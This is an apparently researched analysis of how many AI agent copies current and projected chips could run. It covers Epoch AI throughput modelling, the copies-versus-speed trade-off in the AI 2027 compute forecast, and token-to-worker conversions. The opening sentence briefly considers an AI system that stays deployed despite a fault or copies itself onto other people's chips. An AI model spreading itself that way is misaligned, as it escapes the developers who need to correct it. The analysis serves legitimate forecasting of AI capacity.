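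If a developer corrects a fault within days or weeks, the better starting point for an estimate is the developer's own chips plus those of the cloud companies that serve its model. The world's stock of chips is more relevant to a system that stays in use for a year or more, or one that copies itself onto other people's chips.

### How fast compute grows

The world's AI compute has grown about 3.4 times a year, according to Epoch AI, and a separate dataset of chip sales gives 3.3 times a year since 2022. But growth has slowed. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about six times in 2023. If that continues, growth in total compute will also fall towards 2.5 times a year, because recent additions make up most of the total.

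Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while compute grew 2.6-fold. The figures differ because compute in H100e counts only how many 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second, while the capacity index also includes memory and communication between chips. Agents have long contexts, so better memory helps them more than faster arithmetic does.

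Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth was growing 4.1 times a year, also faster than arithmetic. But its model at the time predicted that capacity for long and short contexts would both grow about 3.4 times a year. That model included communication between chips in a fixed efficiency factor, so it would have missed any improvement in communication, which may explain part of the gap. If the newer estimate is right, each H100e could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, and scaling up an old number of agents by the growth in H100e alone will give too low a number.

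Even at these growth rates, the stock changes little over a few weeks. Growth of 3.4 times a year multiplies it by 3.4^(21/365), or about 1.07, in three weeks.

| Growth in a year | Growth in three weeks | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times | 5.7% | 61% |
| 3.4 times | 7.3% | 84% |
| 4 times | 8.3% | 100% |
| 4.6 times | 9.2% | 114% |

With compute growing fourfold a year, OpenAI would have added about 145,000 H100e to its 1.74 million in three weeks. It could give agents the same amount immediately by reassigning a sixth of its research chips.

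## How many tokens a second the chips can serve

H100e measure rated computing power, so estimating how many copies could run also requires knowing how many tokens a second the chips produce in practice. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a May 2026 post by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, calculates how many output tokens a second the world's Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them had run Kimi K2.6. Posts in the newsletter carry their authors' views, not necessarily Epoch AI's. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and the GB300. Nvidia had sold 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, together about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

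The calculation is for chips in racks of 72. It uses inputs of 8,000 tokens for general use, 25,000 for an average agent request and 128,000 for an agent deep into a long session, each with 1,000 tokens of output. Each copy must write at least 35 tokens a second, roughly the speed customers were getting from Kimi's developer, Moonshot, and from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A GB200 rack can do 7.2e17 FLOP a second in the 4-bit number format used for Kimi's weights, and can read 576 terabytes a second from memory.

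### Reading the input and writing the output

The chips process a request in two stages. During prefill, they read the whole input and build the KV cache, and during decode, they write the output one token at a time. Each stage requires both arithmetic and moving data in and out of memory. The chips can do both at once, for example by loading the next layer's weights while computing the current layer, so Epoch AI assumes that a stage takes as long as the slower of the two.

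In the reading stage, arithmetic takes longer than moving data when the rack serves many copies at once. Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for any one token, so at 2 FLOP per weight a token takes 64 billion FLOP. For 8,000 input tokens that comes to 5.1e14 FLOP, or about 0.7 milliseconds of the rack's time. Attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the other tokens in its context, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per copy. The rack loads the 500 gigabytes of weights once for the whole batch, which takes 0.9 milliseconds, and storing the new KV caches adds almost nothing. With 100 copies, the arithmetic takes about 100 milliseconds and the data movement about 1.

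In the writing stage the balance is reversed. The chips produce the tokens in order, so they have to load the 500 gigabytes again for every token, and 1,000 tokens take 868 milliseconds of loading however many copies share it. Each copy adds about 0.5 milliseconds for re-reading its own KV cache 1,000 times. The arithmetic is small because each step handles only one new token per copy. For B copies, the two stages take:

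reading the input = 1 × B milliseconds (limited by computation)

writing the output = 868 + 0.5 × B milliseconds (limited by memory bandwidth)

With 100 copies, writing takes 918 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are busy for only about 50 of them.

### Overlapping the stages

Because the arithmetic units are mostly idle while the rack writes, providers use that time to start reading the next batch of requests, a technique called chunked prefill. The time per batch is then the larger of the total arithmetic time and the total data-moving time over both stages:

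time per batch = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The two are equal at 869 copies, hence the figure of about 870. With that many copies, doing the stages one after the other would take about 2.2 seconds and overlapping them takes 1.3, so overlapping yields two-thirds more output from the same rack. Above 870 copies, the arithmetic limits the speed, and the rack writes at most 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 a second.

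The crossover is approximate, because the article gives the arithmetic time for writing as 0.3 milliseconds per copy in one place and uses 0.5 in the formula above. With 0.3, the crossover would be nearly 1,100 copies.

A rack can run more than 870 copies, but each extra copy slows the others down. At 35 tokens a second per copy, a rack that writes 400,000 tokens a second, Epoch AI's figure after allowing for real-world losses, could serve about 11,400 copies. Their KV caches would take up about 3.2 of the rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory.

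The number of copies drops to 130 at 25,000 tokens of input because the arithmetic per request grows faster than the data the rack has to move.

### Speculative decoding

Loading the weights takes up most of the writing time, so a copy writes faster if it gets more than one token from each loading. In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. If the draft model proposes four tokens and the large model accepts only the first two, the large model supplies the third itself, so one loading of the weights yields three tokens. The output is as good as if the large model had written every token, because it rejects any guess that doesn't match its own predictions. Many newer models have a built-in component that does the guessing, with the same effect.

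Epoch AI estimates that the best current versions triple the output of the writing stage at a given batch size. They don't speed up the reading stage, so total throughput rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2. The gain also disappears once a rack is limited by arithmetic, because checking several guesses takes more computation, some of it wasted on rejected guesses. The main effect on a busy rack is that it needs fewer copies to reach its maximum. If the guesses required no computation, dividing the memory time by three in the formula above would move the crossover from 870 copies to about 220.

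The factor of three also depends on how predictable the text is, so benchmarks that replay invented text can give the wrong speed. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, deals with this by measuring how many guesses the model accepts on real coding tasks and applying that rate to every test.

### Fitting the calculation to real hardware

With all of this included, Epoch AI's theoretical throughput for a GB200 rack is 610,000 or 640,000 tokens a second at 8,000 tokens of input (the article gives both numbers), and 36 billion for all the Blackwell chips together. Real racks are slower, partly because the chips lose time passing data to each other, which the theoretical figures leave out.

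Epoch AI added three adjustable quantities to cover these losses: the share of rated computing speed the chips achieve, the share of rated memory bandwidth they achieve, and a fixed delay for each step of writing. It chose the values that best matched 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5 on various Nvidia chips, taken from SemiAnalysis's public database. K2.5 appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. The best fit was 65% of rated computing speed, 30% of rated bandwidth and a delay of 5 milliseconds. The bandwidth figure is lower than Epoch AI expected, probably because it also includes the time chips spend communicating.

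These corrections lower the estimate for a GB200 rack to 400,000 tokens a second. The uncorrected theory overestimated the measured runs by a factor of five on average, though by less for runs with high throughput. The corrected figure is still partly an extrapolation, because the largest Kimi runs in the database used far fewer than 72 chips. If full racks lose more time to communication than small groups of chips, the true figure is lower.

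### Why long contexts cost so much

After the corrections, all the Blackwell chips together could generate 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 input tokens per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. Output falls 40-fold when the input grows 16-fold.

Most of this comes from attention. When the input doubles, each of its tokens is compared with twice as many others, so attention takes four times the arithmetic. The rest of the arithmetic for reading the input only doubles. The table uses this scaling to extend the 8,000-token figures for a GB200 rack. The calculation is approximate and ignores real-world losses.

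| Input tokens | Reading, without attention | Attention while reading | Writing 1,000 tokens | Total arithmetic per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.7 ms | 0.3 ms | 0.5 ms | 1.5 ms |
| 25,000 | 2.2 ms | 2.8 ms | 1.3 ms | 6.3 ms |
| 128,000 | 11 ms | 74 ms | 6 ms | 91 ms |

Attention accounts for 30% of the arithmetic in the reading stage at 8,000 tokens and 87% at 128,000. Total arithmetic grows about 60-fold between those two lengths, more than the 40-fold drop in Epoch AI's published figures, which are rounded and come from a fuller model.

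Agents usually need more computing per output token because their contexts keep growing. The number of tokens the world's chips can serve therefore depends heavily on what people use them for. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, counting both input and output. With eight input tokens for each output token, that would be about 560 million output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips could produce several times that many with inputs of 8,000 or 25,000 tokens, but slightly fewer with inputs of 128,000.

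### From H100e to copies

Each of the 3.4 million Blackwell chips counts as about 2.5 H100e, for a total of 8.5 million H100e. Dividing the world totals by 8.5 million gives the output of one H100e, and dividing that output by 35 gives the number of copies one H100e can run. The last column of the table applies these figures to about 870,000 H100e, which is half of OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million at the end of 2025 and roughly the share it was using for inference.

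| Input tokens per request | World's Blackwell chips, output tokens a second | Output tokens a second per H100e | Copies per H100e at 35 tokens a second | Copies on 870,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2,350 | 67 | 59 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 710 | 20 | 17.6 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 59 | 1.7 | 1.5 million |

The same chips could run 1.5 million agents with long contexts, or nearly 18 million with contexts of average length, if all the chips ran a model like Kimi K2.6 and did nothing else. The copies in the table all write continuously, and a faster copy takes a larger share of the output.

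H100e are an imperfect guide to real performance, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, and the gap between chip generations is very large for large models. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports how many coding agents different systems can serve at a fixed speed, using the model DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to NVIDIA, a GB300 served 57.5 agents at 30 tokens a second and an older H200 served 1.4. Counting the H200 as one H100e, the newer chip served about 16 times as many agents per H100e. Some of the gap may be due to tuning, because NVIDIA submitted the settings for its GB300, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and warned that it might have more room for improvement.

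This matters for OpenAI, which had about three chips from the older Hopper generation (H100s and H200s) for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025, based on the chip mix in Epoch AI's estimate. But the Blackwells supplied about 63% of the H100e, or 1.1 million. That is more than the 870,000 in the example, so OpenAI could run all of its inference on Blackwells and use the Hoppers for research. If inference and research got the same mix of chips, and Hoppers were 16 times worse per H100e, the number of copies would be about a third lower.

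The conversion is even less reliable for Anthropic, because Epoch AI fitted its model only to Nvidia hardware and Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips.

### What changes when agents reuse their context

Epoch AI treats every request as a single turn, so the chips read the entire input from scratch each time. It notes in a footnote that a more complete account would include conversations with many turns. The simplification makes a large difference for agents, because almost all of the input in each round is already in the KV cache.

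The AgentX benchmark shows how common this is. Quilici and colleagues recorded the requests that SemiAnalysis staff sent through Claude Code and similar tools, and used 393 of the sessions to test hardware. The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. In one test on eight Nvidia B300 chips, 91% of the input was already in the chips' memory, and the share reached about 96% in other setups.

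If 95% of a 128,000-token input is in the cache, the chips have to read only 6,400 new tokens, and the arithmetic for reading falls from about 85 milliseconds to about 4. Writing still takes 6 milliseconds, so the total falls from 91 to about 10, a ninefold reduction. The chips can't achieve all of that, because they still have to load each copy's KV cache for every step of writing. At 128,000 tokens the cache is about 4.5 gigabytes, and loading it 1,000 times takes about 26 milliseconds at the 30% bandwidth that Epoch AI measured. The gain over the single-turn figure is therefore about fivefold without speculative decoding, though it could approach ninefold with it.

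Real agents would gain somewhat less because they write shorter replies. At 444 output tokens per request, the chips have to process new input more than twice as often for the same amount of output. Even so, the example's estimate of 1.5 million long-context agents could plausibly rise to 7 to 10 million if the model were the same size.

At that scale, memory space would also start to matter. Agents waiting for a tool still need their KV cache when they resume, and the median wait in the AgentX recordings was 3.84 seconds. A GB200 rack can hold the model's weights and about 2,900 caches of 4.5 gigabytes each. About 4,800 such racks equal 870,000 H100e, so the chips' memory could hold caches for about 14 million agents, writing or waiting. Providers can move idle caches to the host computer's cheaper memory and bring them back when the tool finishes. In one test that Quilici and colleagues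 cite, reloading 32,000 tokens this way took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing them took about 2.5 seconds.

The measured results from Artificial Analysis are a useful check on these numbers because the benchmark allows both cache reuse and speculative decoding, and its inputs average about 27,000 tokens, close to Epoch AI's middle case. If a GB300 does 1.5 times as much work as a GB200, in line with its rated speed, Epoch AI's 6 billion tokens a second implies about 2,170 for each GB300, enough for 72 copies at 30 tokens a second. The measured figure is 57.5 copies, only a fifth lower.

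That is good agreement, but errors in opposite directions probably contributed to it. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion weights per token, 50% more than Kimi K2.6, which makes it slower to run. Cache reuse and the agents' pauses for tools both raise the number of agents a chip can serve. The benchmark also requires three-quarters of requests to meet a minimum speed, so most of the agents were writing faster than 30 tokens a second. Epoch AI's model seems to predict the number of medium-context agents to within roughly a factor of two, and its long-context figure is probably too low.

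### How large the leading models are

The larger uncertainty about OpenAI and Anthropic is that their models may cost much more to run than Kimi K2.6. Neither company publishes the size of its models, so Epoch AI estimates their running costs from prices. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI charges $30 for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot sells near cost, which would put GPT-5.5's cost at about $15, nearly four times Kimi's.

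If that is right, the number of copies in the example falls by a factor of about four, from 17.6 million to 4.7 million at 25,000 tokens and from 1.5 million to 390,000 at 128,000. For the long-context agents, this roughly cancels the gain from cache reuse. The correction depends heavily on the guess about profit. If OpenAI kept 75% of its price as profit, GPT-5.5 would cost $7.50 per million tokens to serve, and the correction would be less than a factor of two.

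Estimates of model size support the same conclusion but don't settle the question. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, 50 to 300 billion active weights, is 1.6 to 9 times Kimi's 32 billion. Quilici and colleagues put Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 in the same range as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights in total, but they don't explain how they know. A model can be large in total weights but modest in active weights. The total affects how long the rack takes to load the weights for each step, and the number of active weights affects how much arithmetic it does.

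The design of a model's attention may matter as much as its size. Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed version of each token's record in the KV cache. This greatly reduces how much data the chips load while writing, but requires three to four times as much attention arithmetic per token written. Qwen3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, replaces standard attention in some of its layers with a method whose stored record stays the same size however long the context gets. DeepSeek V4 and MiniMax M3 use forms of attention that look at only part of the context.

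Such designs avoid much of the fourfold increase in attention arithmetic each time the input doubles in length, so they could serve long contexts with far less computation than the 500 million figure implies. OpenAI and Anthropic both have strong reasons to use something similar, because agents make up a growing part of their traffic, but neither has said what it uses. These unknown choices affect the estimate for 128,000 tokens most, because attention accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the arithmetic across both stages at that length, compared with about half at 8,000.

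## Choosing between more copies and faster copies

The calculation for Kimi K2.6 held every copy at 35 tokens a second. A developer could also use the same chips to run fewer, faster copies. In April 2025, Dean worked through this choice for OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, written by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, AI overtakes people at every mental task by the end of 2027.

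### The inputs

Dean expects OpenBrain to have an average of 7 million H100e in the first quarter of 2027. He gives 6% of them, or about 400,000, to agents that do AI research. A larger share would leave too few chips for experiments, which he expects to become the main bottleneck once research labour is plentiful.

He assumes that the agents run on a chip OpenBrain designs itself, because he expects AI to have automated much of chip design by then. Each chip does the work of 100 H100s and reads 720 terabytes a second from 17.8 terabytes of memory. That is 7.2 terabytes a second per H100e, compared with 3.2 for Nvidia's B200. The 400,000 H100e equal 4,000 of these chips.

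Dean's footnote on memory is probably wrong. It describes 360 stacks of 24 gigabytes each, which would hold only 8.6 terabytes. Stacks of 48 gigabytes would hold 17.3 terabytes and would be consistent with the Nvidia chips he lists, so the larger figure is probably roughly right.

The model has 10 trillion weights. Dean starts from an estimate of 200 billion active weights for GPT-4o and assumes a thousand times GPT-4's training compute. The square-root rule then gives 6.3 trillion, which he rounds up. The 10 trillion figure is "dense-equivalent", so the model costs as much to run as one that uses 10 trillion weights for every token. A model with 20 trillion weights that uses 2.5 trillion for each token would count as the same size.

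### The speed of one copy

To write one token for every copy in a batch, the chips read the weights once and each copy's KV cache once. This gives:

speed of a copy = memory bandwidth ÷ (weights + batch size × cache per copy)

The formula covers only the writing stage, and leaves out the time the chips spend reading new input.

Stored at 4 bits each, the weights take up 5 terabytes. Dean reserves another 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for caches. He estimates that each copy needs a 25-gigabyte cache for an average context of 20,000 tokens, so one chip can hold 440 copies. Each step reads the weights and all the caches, 16 terabytes in total, so at 720 terabytes a second each copy generates 45 tokens a second. With one model on each of 1,000 chips, OpenBrain could run 440,000 copies at that speed.

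At the other extreme, Dean spreads each model over ten chips and runs only ten copies in a batch. Together the chips read 7,200 terabytes a second, and each step needs about 5.3 terabytes, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens a second. But 1,000 chips then run only 1,000 copies.

The fast copies run 30 times as fast as the slow ones, but there are only 1/440 as many. Total output falls 93%, from 19.8 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Each reading of the weights serves 440 copies in the slow setting but only ten in the fast one.

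In this formula, all of the loss in total output comes from using a smaller batch, and none comes from spreading the model over more chips. Ten chips with a batch of 440 would generate 450 tokens a second per copy, ten times the single-chip speed, and total output would stay the same. Real chips have to pass data to each other for every token, but Dean assumes the connections are fast enough for this not to matter.

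### Settings between the extremes

For early 2027, Dean estimates 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second each. He doesn't show how he got there, but the formula reproduces his numbers. On 4,000 chips, 300,000 copies come to 75 per chip. With one model on each chip, each copy would write about 105 tokens a second. If each model is instead spread over four chips with a batch of 300, the four chips together read 2,880 terabytes a second and each step requires reading 12.5 terabytes, so each copy writes about 230 tokens a second.

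The table applies the formula to all 4,000 chips. The third row is an added example.

| Chips per model | Batch size | Tokens a second per copy | Copies | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 45 | 1,760,000 | 79 million |
| 4 | 300 | 230 | 300,000 | 69 million |
| 10 | 100 | 960 | 40,000 | 38 million |
| 10 | 10 | 1,350 | 4,000 | 5 million |

Going from 45 to 230 tokens a second reduces total output by only 13%. The next fourfold increase in speed reduces it by 44%, and the last 40% increase removes 86% of what is left. The slowest setting therefore looks attractive only to a developer that cares about nothing but total output, and the fastest only for work that has to happen strictly in order.

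Steinhardt's rule for trading copies for speed gives a larger loss of output than Dean's formula at moderate speeds and a smaller loss at extreme speeds. Under Steinhardt's rule, going from 45 to 230 would more than halve the output, and going from 45 to 1,350 would divide it by 5.5. Dean's formula divides the output by 15 when going from 45 to 1,350.

Dean calls his choice of a middle point naive speculation, based on a roughly even preference for faster copies and more copies. He expects developers to lean slightly towards speed in 2028, because extra copies should add less and less as models approach the limits of intelligence.

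Different hardware would shift the whole tradeoff between the number of copies and their speed. Cerebras's WSE-3, a single chip the size of a silicon wafer, has 29 times the bandwidth of Dean's projected chip but only 44 gigabytes of memory. Just storing the 5 terabytes of weights would take 114 of them, at $2 million to $3 million each.

### The size of the cache

The cache per copy matters more than any other number in the formula, apart from the bandwidth. In the main text Dean gives 20,000 tokens of context, 250 layers and a hidden dimension of 50,000, which is how many numbers each layer uses to represent a token. The cache stores two such sets of numbers per token in every layer, a key and a value. At half a byte per number:

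20,000 × 250 × 50,000 × 2 × 0.5 bytes = 250 gigabytes

That is ten times the 25 gigabytes he uses, because he multiplies by 0.1 in a footnote to account for "grouped query attention". Each layer of a model makes many comparisons between tokens in parallel, and in this design several of them share one stored record.

Without the reduction, one chip could hold only 44 copies. Running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second would also be impossible, because the caches for a batch of 300 would need 75 terabytes and four chips have 71.

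Judging by Kimi K2.6, a tenfold reduction looks easy to achieve. Its cache takes about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, or 0.7 at 20,000. Dean's model has ten times as many weights, but doubling a model's width quadruples its weights and only doubles its cache. Its cache should therefore be roughly three to ten times as large as Kimi's, or 2 to 7 gigabytes at 20,000 tokens. Dean's figure of 25 gigabytes is cautious by comparison, although Kimi's compression requires extra attention arithmetic.

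His figure of 20,000 tokens of context looks too low. The coding sessions in the Artificial Analysis benchmark average about 27,000 tokens of input, and the median request in the AgentX recordings had 142,000. The next table shows how fast 300,000 copies would run on the 4,000 chips with different caches.

| Context and compression | Cache per copy | Tokens a second per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens, compressed like Kimi K2.6 (upper estimate) | 7 GB | about 400 |
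| 20,000 tokens, Dean's compression | 25 GB | 230 |
| 27,000 tokens, Dean's compression | 34 GB | 190 |
| 142,000 tokens, Dean's compression | 178 GB | 49 |
| 20,000 tokens, no compression | 250 GB | does not fit |

Longer contexts slow each copy down, while stronger compression speeds it up. With 142,000 tokens of context and compression like Kimi's, each copy would write about 145 tokens a second, somewhat below Dean's figure.

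### Real-world losses

Dean assumes that the chips achieve their full rated bandwidth, with no delay between steps. Epoch AI fitted a model to measured runs on Nvidia chips and found that they achieved 30% of rated bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per step. A copy that writes 230 tokens a second, one at a time, has only 4.3 milliseconds for each, which is less than the delay alone. With both losses, a step would take about 19.5 milliseconds and a copy would write 51 tokens a second. Speculative decoding could raise that to about 150. The losses might be smaller on the projected chip, because Dean assumes its memory is stacked directly on top of the processor.

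The formula also leaves out the limit set by a chip's arithmetic speed. At 2 FLOP per weight, a model that uses 10 trillion weights for every token needs 20 trillion FLOP per token. Each chip in Dean's early-2027 setting generates 17,250 tokens a second, which would take 3.5e17 FLOP a second. A chip equivalent to 100 H100s could do about 4e17 FLOP a second in a 4-bit format, if its speed doubles each time the numbers halve in length. Dean's setting would therefore need 86% of the chip's rated speed for output tokens alone, but Epoch AI measured 65% on real chips.

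The version of the model that uses 2.5 trillion of its 20 trillion weights at a time would need only a quarter of the arithmetic. But the full set of weights would take up 10 terabytes, and a large batch would need nearly all of them at every step, which would cut the speed from 230 to about 165.

Despite all this, Dean's total output of 172 tokens a second per H100e is reasonable by current standards. Epoch AI's figure for Kimi K2.6 with 25,000 tokens of input is 710, and dividing that by four to account for GPT-5.5's higher estimated cost gives 177. The two results are close partly by luck, because Dean's model is probably much larger than GPT-5.5, which lowers his result, while leaving out the losses raises it.

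### The forecast for 2027

Dean repeats the estimate for each quarter of 2027. The last row of the table multiplies his copies by their speed.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100e for research agents | 400,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1 million |
| Model size (parameters) | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 5 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens a second per copy | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
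| Total tokens a second | 69 million | 116 million | 180 million | 258 million |

The model shrinks even as the agents go from superhuman coders to superintelligence, because Dean expects automated research to find far more efficient algorithms. This makes the last two columns the least certain. AI Futures Project says its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and that the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen about five times slower or faster.

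The formula reproduces the figures for the last three quarters to within about 1% if each model runs on six chips and the cache stays at 25 gigabytes. So Dean seems to have kept the cache the same size while the model shrank to a fifth of its original size, which is pessimistic. If the smaller model were narrower with the same number of layers, its cache would shrink to about 11 gigabytes, and the fourth quarter's 600,000 copies could each write about 860 tokens a second instead of 430.

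The supplement's summary gives a higher figure for the end of 2027: about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. That is about 670 tokens a second per copy and 670 million in total, 2.6 times as much as the table implies. Dean doesn't explain the difference. Part of it may be that the table shows averages over the quarter, while the summary describes the end of the quarter. A smaller cache would also close most of the gap, since 10,000 chips with 11-gigabyte caches could run a million copies at about 590 tokens a second. The table's figures are safer to use because they follow from the stated inputs.

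The scenario uses fewer, faster copies than the supplement. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which the scenario treats as equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. In June it runs 250,000 copies on 6% of its compute. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at about 50 times human speed, so each week is about a year for this workforce. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, it runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5 before the end of the year.

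In its chart of the trade-off, AI Futures Project assumes that humans think at 10 words, or about 13 tokens, a second. On that baseline, Agent-3 writes 400 tokens a second and its copies together produce 80 million a second, compared with Dean's 69 million for the first quarter. Agent-4's copies produce 200 million, compared with Dean's 180 million for the third. The scenario and the supplement therefore give similar totals for what the chips can produce, but divide them differently between copies and speed.

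These workforces speed up research by much less than their size suggests. Fifty thousand coders at 30 times human speed do the work of 1.5 million, but in the scenario, bottlenecks and diminishing returns from more coding mean that algorithmic progress is only four times as fast.

### How the 2025 inputs compare with estimates

By October 2026, outsiders could check Dean's compute inputs for 2025 against estimates made after the year had ended.

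| Input | Dean, April 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| World stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million bought, 12 to 16 million running |
| Leading company, average for 2025 | 1 million H100e | 0.9 to 1.1 million (calculated for OpenAI) |
| Leading company's share in late 2025 | 9% | 10 to 15% of running chips |

The calculated row assumes that OpenAI had between 384,000 and 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024, the range given by Epoch AI's two methods, and 1.74 million a year later. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a slightly lower world total in January, but that would still be within a fifth of Dean's number, which is a good result for a forecast.

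Dean's figures for 2026 and early 2027 also look realistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could reach 7 million H100e by the end of 2026, which equals Dean's average for the first quarter.

The inputs that turn chips into agents have been tested much less. The 6% share comes from a section on how companies divide their compute, which Dean describes as "a best guess not an informed forecast", and the in-house chip is a projection. If OpenBrain had to use Nvidia's B200s instead, the same 400,000 H100e would have less than half the memory bandwidth, and total output would fall in proportion.

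The 10-trillion-parameter model, on the other hand, looks too large. In Dean's example, a model's dense-equivalent size is half its total weights. Kimi K3, which Quilici and colleagues compare with Anthropic's leading models, would therefore count as about 1.4 trillion parameters, a seventh of the assumed size. The same chips could run several times as many copies of a model that size, or run the copies faster.

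### What the authors and critics have said since

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concluded that quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the pace the group had predicted for 2025. In a reply to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that AI companies' revenue was running ahead of the forecast. The score for how much AI speeds up research was only 17%, but he attributed most of that to a revised estimate of how large the effect had been to begin with.

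Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, that the team did much of the compute forecast early and carried it into the scenario largely unchanged. He said that changing the compute numbers later generally wouldn't have altered the story much, whereas moving the date of superhuman AI would have meant rewriting most of it.

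Lifland thinks the forecast should have included a closer race, because compute turned out to be less concentrated than assumed. At the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had about 90% as many H100e as OpenAI, and Anthropic had about 70% as many. A count of agents for one leading company therefore leaves out several others that could run populations of similar size. The five largest developers together had about 3.5 times OpenAI's compute.

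The group has also changed the milestone that starts the scenario's rapid phase. The old milestone, the "superhuman coder", was an AI workforce as productive as 30 copies of each of a company's human coders, all working 30 times as fast. The 50,000 sped-up coders of March 2027 would meet that standard for a company with about 1,700 human coders. The new milestone, the "automated coder", only requires AI to replace the existing coders. Reaching it depends less on compute, because a company no longer needs enough chips to match a workforce 900 times as productive as its own.

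In AXRP, Lifland also recalled that in the group's newer model, unlimited coding labour would speed up AI software research by about 15 times, because researchers would still have to choose good experiments and wait for chips to run them. If that is right, a company that already has hundreds of thousands of capable coding agents would gain little from adding more, and would do better to improve its agents' judgement about which experiments to run.

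The forecasters' expected dates have moved back. At publication, 2027 was their most likely year for superhuman AI, and their medians were somewhat later. In the interview, Lifland said the median date for AI that beats top experts at nearly every mental task was 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, and 2035 for himself. He added that recent progress might bring those dates forward a little. Both thought the most likely year was still around 2028 or 2029.

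A later date would mean more copies. If the supply of chips for research agents kept growing 2.25 times a year, Dean's rate for the world's stock, it would be about five times larger after a two-year delay. It could then run about 3 million copies, up from 600,000 in late 2027, at the same speed and before any further gains in efficiency.

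## Converting tokens into human workers

To compare Dean's copies with a human workforce, analysts need to estimate how much AI output equals one person's working day. They base this on how fast people think, read or type, on how many tokens a model uses for tasks that take people a known time, or on the computing power of the human brain. For the same chips, the results range from a few hundred thousand workers to several hundred million.

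### Human thinking, reading and typing speeds

Dividing Epoch AI's estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day for GPT-5 by the number of tokens a person gets through in eight hours gives an equivalent number of workers. The table shows the results for the baselines in earlier estimates and for ordinary typing and reading speeds.

| Human baseline | Tokens a second | Tokens in eight hours | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
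|---|---|---|---|
| Typing at 45 words a minute | 1 | 28,800 | 660 million |
| Inner monologue at 100 tokens a minute (Aschenbrenner) | 1.7 | 48,000 | 400 million |
| Reading at 238 words a minute | 5.3 | 152,000 | 125 million |
| Thinking at 380 words a minute (Epoch AI) | 8.4 | 243,000 | 78 million |
| Expert thought at 10 tokens a second (Davidson) | 10 | 288,000 | 66 million |
| Thinking at 10 words a second (Dean) | 13.3 | 384,000 | 49 million |

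The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 13, although the AI is the same in both.

Typing speed is a poor basis for converting GPT-5's tokens into human workers, because much of the model's output is hidden reasoning, and typing speed leaves out the time people spend thinking before they type. The comparison would be fairer if it counted only the text that users see. Reading speed is more useful for judging how fast a model takes in documents than how fast it works through a problem.

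Thinking speed is the closest match, but estimates of it are uncertain. Epoch AI's baseline assumes eight hours of uninterrupted thought at 380 words a minute, which few office workers manage. If a person thinks at that rate for only half the day, the baseline falls to about 120,000 tokens and the estimated number of AI workers doubles. On the other hand, a baseline in words leaves out the thinking people do without words.

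### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

The 19 trillion figure comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 Epoch AI newsletter post by Denain, Ho and Sevilla. They derived it in two ways, from OpenAI's chips and from its users.

The post uses reporting by The Information to estimate that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 800,000 to 1.4 million. It assumes that 44% of these, or 480,000, were running models and did about 1e25 FLOP a day. An H100 can do about 2e15 8-bit calculations a second, so 480,000 of them could do about 8e25 a day at full speed, which implies a utilisation of about 12%. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, 1e25 FLOP is enough for 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which the post rounds to 10 to 100 trillion.

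They based the figure for users on the 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages sent each day in June 2025, almost six times as many as a year earlier, and extrapolated to 4 billion by September. They assumed 4,000 tokens a message, which gives 16 trillion tokens a day, and added a quarter for customers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API), for a total of 20 trillion.

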